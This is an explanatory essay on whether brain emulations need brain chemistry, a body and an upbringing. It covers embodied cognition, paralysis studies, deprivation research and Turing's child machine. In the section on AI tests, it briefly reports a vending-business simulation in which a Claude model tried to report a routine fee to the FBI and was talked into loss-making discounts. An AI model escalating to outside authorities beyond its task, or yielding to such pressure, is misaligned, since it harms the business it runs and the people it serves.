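Current brain models have almost none of this chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues list neuromodulation among the crucial mechanisms that modellers still largely omit. The mouse cortex simulated on the Fugaku supercomputer has no neuromodulators, and experimenters had to supply the dopamine signal for the virtual fly that learned to avoid an odour. A large model with fixed chemistry cannot become drowsy in the way a brain does. The sceptics are therefore right that existing brain models lack the full range of human thought.

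When neural simulations leave out brain chemistry, it is mostly because the data are missing. A wiring map made with an electron microscope shows little about which receptors each synapse has, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that measurements of neuromodulators and neuropeptides across whole brains are still sparse. They also say it is unresolved which of these details matter. Modellers can add a chemical to their equations without any new principle, but they would have to guess where it goes and what it does there.

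*Whole-Brain Multimodal Neuroimaging Model Using Serotonin Receptor Maps Explains Non-linear Functional Effects of LSD* (Deco and colleagues, 2018) describes a coarse model of the human brain with about 90 regions. LSD acts largely through one type of serotonin receptor, and brain scans had already shown how common this receptor is in each region. The researchers changed each region's gain in proportion to the amount of receptor there. The model then matched the brain activity of people who had taken LSD, and matched it less well when the researchers shuffled the receptor map or used the map of another receptor.

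Each region in that model stands for hundreds of millions of neurons, so the model cannot think in any state. It is still a useful example, because a measured map of a neuromodulator's receptors improved it as modellers had hoped. There would be little reason to expect this improvement if computers could not reproduce the effects of mood and alertness.

### AI on tests of emotion, creativity and practical judgement

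Nobody can yet give these tests to a simulated human brain. Researchers have given them to language models, which are neural networks that resemble the brain much less than such a simulation would, and the results count against the view that networks are good only at analysis.

Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests*, gave six models five standard tests. In one question, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is getting the credit. The best answer is that Michael should talk to his superior, and the other three are to argue with the colleague, silently resent him or steal an idea back. The models averaged 81%, while people had averaged 56% in the studies that originally validated the tests. One of the models, GPT-4, then wrote new questions, and 467 people who took the old and new versions found them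 about equally difficult.

The models did less well on creativity. *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026) compared several models with 100,000 people on a task that asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible. A program scores each list by how rarely the words occur in similar contexts. GPT-4 beat the human average, but the more creative half of the people, as a group, beat every model, and the top tenth did so by a wider margin. The more creative people also wrote better stories and poems.

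The word task does not quite measure what Gelernter has in mind, because it rewards choosing unrelated words, while an analogy depends on finding a connection that other people have missed. Each of the model's lists looks original by itself, but the scores don't reflect how similar the lists are to one another. One version of GPT-4 included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, whereas the most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in about 1.4%.

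Tests of practical judgement use everyday situations like those in Sternberg's Rainbow Project. In *Large Language Models Can Outperform Humans in Social Situational Judgments* (Mittelstädt et al., 2024), five chatbots and 276 people picked the best and worst responses to awkward social situations. Three of the chatbots did significantly better than the people.

Running a business is a harder test, because bad decisions have later consequences. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models manage a simulated vending machine for months of simulated time, starting with $500. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. The only person who tried it finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In one run, it treated the business as closed and the ordinary daily fee as a crime, which it tried to report to the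 FBI.

*Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic then let a later Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model found suppliers and answered customers competently, but it also sold metal cubes at a loss and let staff talk it into discounts. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that newer models had mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still persuade them to consider bad deals. All these models are now well behind the best available, so the results are better evidence of what networks could do by 2025 than of their limits.

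### How far these results apply to a simulated brain

These models learned to comfort a colleague and to think of unrelated words the same way they learned algebra, through adjustments to the connections of a network rather than from programmed rules. This is strong evidence against the idea that networks of simple units can handle only analysis. It also counts against Gelernter's view that a computer must simulate the nuances of human emotion before it can be creative, unless the models picked up the effects of emotion from the human writing they were trained on. That is quite possible, and he would then be right that creativity requires emotion but would have overestimated how hard it is to supply.

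A person or model may score highly on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Choosing the best of four answers is easier than noticing, without a prompt, that a colleague is upset. The models' training data may also have included some of the questions or discussions of similar ones. The clearest example is E.V.R., who could solve social problems as well as anyone when a researcher described them to him. He would probably have done well on a written test of practical judgement. He struggled only when he had to make a series of choices and deal with the consequences, and the early vending-machine models had a similar weakness. A fair test of an artificial brain should therefore include long tasks in which its earlier decisions affect what happens later.

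Success by conventional AI is also only indirect evidence about brain simulations. Like the language model trained on a diary, these systems match what people write without reproducing the brain processes that cause it. Their success makes it more likely that computation can produce emotional and practical skills, but modellers would still not know how many receptors or hormones a copied brain must include to have those skills. A language model's failure would not show that a copy must fail too, because the copy would have a ventromedial cortex and the language model has nothing built to resemble one.

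A working emulation would allow a more direct experiment. Researchers could give it the card game and an IQ test, silence its ventromedial cortex, and repeat both. If its IQ stayed the same but it began to favour decks A and B, the emulation would have reproduced both the human ability to avoid bad decks and the loss of that ability after damage to this region. If it had favoured those decks from the start, the modellers would know that they had left out something important and roughly where in the brain to look for it.

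## Whether a simulated brain needs a body and an upbringing

To play the Iowa gambling task, an emulated brain would need some way to see the cards and pick a deck. If Damasio is right that bodily reactions steer people away from bad choices, it would also need some equivalent of a heart and skin. Supporters of embodied cognition hold that an animal thinks with its body and surroundings as well as its brain, so a model of the brain alone would leave out part of the mind.

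### Thinking with the body

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) that what an animal perceives depends on what it can do. The philosopher Andy Clark argued in *Being There* (1997) that people use their bodies and surroundings to avoid calculations their brains would otherwise have to make.

Catching a high ball is a good example. A fielder could try to work out the ball's speed and angle and predict where it will land, but there is an easier method. Ignoring air resistance, the ball's height at time t is (g/2) × t × (T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and T is the length of the flight. Its horizontal distance from the landing point is v × (T − t), where v is its horizontal speed. Someone standing at the landing point therefore looks up at an angle α given by

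tan α = height / distance = g × t / 2v

which rises at a constant rate. If it rises faster and faster, the ball will land behind the fielder, who should run back. If it slows down, the fielder should run forward. A fielder who keeps the rate constant will meet the ball without ever having predicted where it would land. A brain model without legs could not use this method, but a simulated fielder on a simulated field could.

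Gelernter (2014), in *The Grand Analogy*, uses emotion to argue that a humanlike mind needs a body. An embarrassed person blushes, feels the blush and becomes more embarrassed. He also considers growing up essential, because people treat a toddler who can walk differently from an infant who cannot. He concludes that no robot could acquire a humanlike mind unless it grew and changed physically while living among people.

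These arguments combine three claims that need separate answers:

- a brain needs input and output to work properly;
- it needs signals from the rest of the body, such as hormones, to think as people do;
- it needs a history of acting in the world and learning from other people.

### What a vat would have to do

Philosophers often imagine a living brain in a vat, with a computer feeding it the signals it would normally receive. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, asked what such a vat would have to do. It would have to send more blood to whichever neurons were active and let the brain adjust its own glucose supply. The computer would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's attempts to move its eyes. They conclude that any working vat would really be a substitute body, partly under the brain's control.

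Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, argue that consciousness requires a living body and not just neurons. Even philosophers who stress the body's importance disagree about this. Hanna, in *Minding the Body*, describes Clark as cautiously concluding that the machinery of consciousness is all neural, and rejects that conclusion.

To match human ability, a simulated brain does not need much of what a vat would have to supply to a living one. Simulated neurons do not need oxygen, and a programmer can keep their glucose at a healthy level. Vision is harder to supply, because what the eyes send depends on where the brain has just pointed them. The solution is to give the brain a simulated body whose movements change what it senses. Minnick and colleagues gave virtual flies this kind of feedback, and without it the flies found almost no odour sources.

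The amount of sensory data is manageable. Each human optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, so updating every fibre in both nerves each millisecond would take about 2 billion updates a second. An event-driven model of a human brain needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ synapse updates a second, 200,000 times as many.

Simulating the body accurately may take more effort. Cosmelli and Thompson describe experiments in which infant ferrets heard sounds as if through adult ears. The results suggested that changes in how the growing auditory cortex represents the direction of a sound came entirely from changes in the ears. A copied brain that received a standard pair of simulated ears might therefore misjudge where sounds came from. Cosmelli and Thompson also describe research on feeding in a sea slug, whose muscles respond slowly and in ways that depend on what they have just done. The slug's movements therefore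 depend on its muscles as well as its nervous system, so a model of the muscles has to include these properties.

People can adjust to altered sensory input. In 1955 the psychologist Richard Held gave volunteers a device that shifted sounds to the left or right, and they partly corrected for the error after walking around with it. A copied brain could probably do the same if its synapses could change, but a minimal brain emulation with fixed synapses could not, so it would need a body much closer to the original.

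A robot body also requires the simulation to run fast enough to keep up with the physical world. The Fudan model takes one to two minutes to simulate a second of brain activity, so a robot it controlled would still be reacting to a thrown ball long after the ball had landed. A virtual body avoids this problem because its world can run as slowly as the simulated brain.

### People who cannot move

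Severe paralysis can show how much an adult mind depends on movement. In locked-in syndrome, a rare condition, damage to the brainstem leaves a person unable to speak or move their limbs, and usually able to make only vertical eye movements. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* reports that the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, is mostly unaffected. *Neuroscience of consciousness in the locked‐in syndrome* (Maciejewicz, 2022) describes the condition as total paralysis with intact consciousness and cognitive capacity.

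The evidence is less clear for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the neurons controlling the muscles. *Screening for Cognitive Function in Complete Immobility Using Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that about half of patients have cognitive deficits, mostly mild and limited to one area, while 5 to 15% develop dementia. Studies conflict on whether thinking gets worse as patients lose movement. Even when it does, immobility may not be the cause, because the disease can damage parts of the brain involved in thought.

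*Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* tested a patient who had no reliable control of any muscle, using a computer that responded to the patient's brain signals. The patient was slow to learn new associations but could still form equivalence classes, as healthy people do. For example, someone who has learned that A goes with B and B with C treats A and C as belonging together without further teaching. This is a kind of reasoning, and the patient could do it without any usable movement, though a single case is limited evidence.

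So an adult can think well while hardly moving. But nearly all these people had moved normally for decades before they became ill, and they still have hormones, a heartbeat and, in many cases, feeling throughout the body. Their abilities are good evidence that thinking doesn't require constant movement, but little evidence about whether a brain could do without bodily signals or could have developed without movement.

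### Hormones and other bodily signals

Cosmelli and Thompson's best example of a bodily signal is the hormone cortisol. Under stress, the hypothalamus at the base of the brain signals the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands above the kidneys to release cortisol. Cortisol helps raise blood glucose. It also travels to the brain, where receptors detect it and help control further release.

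A modeller could represent the amount of cortisol in the blood, c, with one equation:

dc/dt = r − kc

The simulated brain sets the rate of release, r, and k is how quickly the body clears the hormone. If half of the hormone disappears each hour, an eighth is left three hours after release stops. Even thousands of equations like this would add almost nothing to the computation needed to simulate 100 trillion synapses, because hormone levels change over minutes or hours and a single concentration affects many cells.

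The hard part is finding out what each hormone does to each kind of neuron, and modellers lack the same kind of data for neuromodulators. Cosmelli and Thompson would add that brain and body affect each other so densely that nobody can separate them. That is a good reason to simulate them together, but it does not show that a computer cannot simulate both. Most of the body's influence reaches the brain through nerves and blood, so a model that got those signals right could leave out much of what happens inside a liver or a muscle.

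Gelernter himself allows for this reply in Inference's *The Mind in Its Place*, where he writes that mental life needs something like a brain and a body, "or an accurate reproduction of certain aspects of the body". He adds that computer science offers nothing on how to build one. He is probably right, but physiologists know something about it, and modellers can use their results.

He also thinks a machine could imitate the effects of a body without having one. TIME's *Encounters with the Arch-Genius, David Gelernter* quotes him saying that computers already have more than enough capacity to mimic low-focus thought, the drowsy end of his cognitive spectrum. Researchers would ask people which emotions they associate with a vast number of images and sensations, and a program would learn from the answers. The result would still be a zombie in his sense, so he insists on a human body mainly because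 he thinks a real mind needs one, and only partly because of what a machine could do without it.

### Learning by moving

The classic evidence that a brain needs a history of action comes from a 1963 experiment with kittens. Held and Alan Hein raised the kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day when they put them in pairs on a lighted carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its movements carried the other around in a small basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass surface with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

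The riders might have been unused to walking or afraid to move. Hein and colleagues controlled for this in 1970 by covering one eye at a time, so that each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. Each kitten then avoided the cliff when it looked through the walking eye but not when it looked through the riding eye, which a general fear of moving could hardly explain.

But walking may not be essential. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues found that kittens that did not walk could still learn to judge depth if they had toy racing cars to watch, or if they could start a go-cart by lifting their heads. The researchers concluded that the original riders had probably failed because they paid less attention. Several teams found that people could adapt to distorting lenses without moving themselves, though others found that active movement helped.

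The kitten experiments are still a reason for caution about training an artificial brain on recorded video alone. Even if attention is what matters, an animal usually pays attention because something depends on what it sees. But the body doesn't have to be made of flesh, since a simulated kitten that chose where to walk would also control what it saw.

### What deprivation does to IQ

Human children provide much stronger evidence about upbringing, because one study assigned it at random. In 2001 the Bucharest Early Intervention Project began following 136 children aged 6 to 31 months in six Romanian institutions. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that the researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to foster families. The others received the care they would have had without the study.

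Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested the participants again at 18:

| Upbringing | People tested | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Institution, then usual care | 46 | 64.7 |
| Institution, then foster care | 49 | 73.5 |
| Never in an institution | 40 | 94.8 |

Foster care raised IQ by about 9 points, measured nearly 14 years after the project stopped running the foster homes. The gain was largest in verbal comprehension, at about 11 points, while the differences in working memory and visual reasoning could be due to chance. The gap between the first and last rows is about 30 points, but deprivation may not explain all of it. Children were not randomly assigned to institutions, and those who entered one may also have had poorer nutrition or care before birth.

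Humphreys and colleagues examined why the foster children did better. The quality of care observers recorded in early childhood statistically accounted for about half of the benefit. A child's sense of security with the caregiver accounted for 71%, though the two overlap. Motor development, height, weight and the hormonal response to stress did not significantly explain the benefit. The study had too few participants to be conclusive, but it suggests that the children benefited more from a close relationship than from better physical development.

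All these children had human brains and bodies, and many still ended up with very low scores. If engineers built a good copy of a newborn's brain and gave it little attention, they should expect it to do badly too. They could easily blame the result on faulty neurons by mistake.

### An educated copy and an untaught machine

Copying an adult avoids this problem. The adult has already spent years moving, talking and learning from others, and the copy benefits from those years if the scan captures their effects on the synapses. Gelernter's toddler needs people to treat it as a toddler, but with copying this has to happen only once, in the original person's childhood. The copy would still need new experiences to keep learning, but it would not have to learn from scratch what a joke is.

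A newly designed brain has no such past, and its makers cannot take the missing details from the human genome either. The genome has about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters, which hold at most 6 billion bits, or about one bit for every 17,000 synapses in an adult brain. It can supply general rules for growing a brain, but most of the detail has to come from chance and experience.

Turing preferred to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He thought an adult mind came from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. He guessed that a program able to play the imitation game well would need up to a billion binary digits, and reckoned that sixty people could write it in fifty years if they never made a mistake. He hoped a child's mind would be easier to program because it would be like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank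 sheets".

Turing did not expect anyone to build a good child machine at the first attempt. He proposed teaching one version, seeing how well it learned, then changing it and trying again. He compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might correct it.

Turing thought rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching, because they carry so little information. A yes-or-no signal can at best halve the possibilities. Picking one word out of 1,024 takes ten such signals, so a pupil would need 2,500 of them to discover a 250-word poem. The teacher therefore also needs a language for giving instructions. Turing taught a simple child machine a few things, but considered his method too unorthodox to count as a success.

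Turing was not much concerned about the lack of a body. He admitted that a machine without legs could not fetch coal and that other children would make fun of it at school, but he argued that Helen Keller had shown education was possible as long as teacher and pupil could communicate. Keller is a less convincing example than he suggests, because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and afterwards she could still touch, smell and walk. Her education shows that a mind can develop without two important senses, but leaves open whether one can develop without a body.

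Two years earlier, Turing had considered giving a machine cameras, microphones and wheels and letting it explore the countryside. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that Turing called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine but rejected it as too slow and impractical. Turing suggested that a "brain" more or less without a body should instead start with games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics, all of which programs without bodies now do very well.

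Today's language models are in some ways child machines. They start with random connections and learn almost everything from examples, without a body or a parent. Their success is strong evidence that a machine can acquire a great deal of human ability from text written by people who did have bodies. It is weaker evidence that a brain-like machine could do without a body if it had to learn from as few words as a child hears. Children can test a guess by reaching for something or asking about it, which may be one reason they need so many fewer words.

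Teaching a brain model would also take a long time on present computers. At the Fudan model's speed, an 18-year childhood would take about 1,100 to 2,200 years. A faster computer could shorten this, but human teachers could not speak a hundred times faster to keep up. The teaching would have to succeed only once, because engineers could then copy the educated model.

### Brain models with bodies so far

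No existing brain model has had anything like a childhood. Most work on giving these models bodies uses flies, and some of it includes training. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network with a fly's wiring to walk, turn and fly in a virtual body (*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*). The network first imitated controllers that could already perform these movements, then improved by trial and error. In the sharpest turns, its heading was off by 8.3 degrees on average, compared with 13.6 degrees for a rewired network given the same training.

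Beyond the fly, Jin and colleagues point to a model that simulates a worm's brain, body and surroundings together, and to artificial agents in a virtual zebrafish that reproduced activity seen across a real fish's brain. They say such projects often cover only particular subsystems or simple nervous systems. This work makes it reasonable to expect that engineers can connect a larger brain model to a body, but it provides no evidence yet that a brain model can learn language or social judgement by living in one.

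### When the need for a body would be fatal

A need for senses, muscles and hormones would make an artificial brain more expensive to build, but not impossible. Engineers already build simple versions of senses and muscles, and reproducing hormones is mainly a matter of measurement. The need for a body would rule out an artificial brain only if some mental ability depended on a property of living tissue that no model of the body could reproduce. Thompson and Cosmelli's case for a living body concerns experience and does not identify such an ability.

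The need for an upbringing is a more serious problem for neuro-inspired design. Gelernter argues in *The Grand Analogy* that simulated bodies cannot interact with people in human ways, and that nobody becomes a thinking person without such interaction. If he is right, a newly designed brain in a virtual world could have excellent neurons and still never develop ordinary social understanding. Its makers would have to give it a robot body that people were willing to treat as a child for years, unless recorded human experience proved a good enough substitute. A copy of an adult would not have this problem, because the original person had already grown up.
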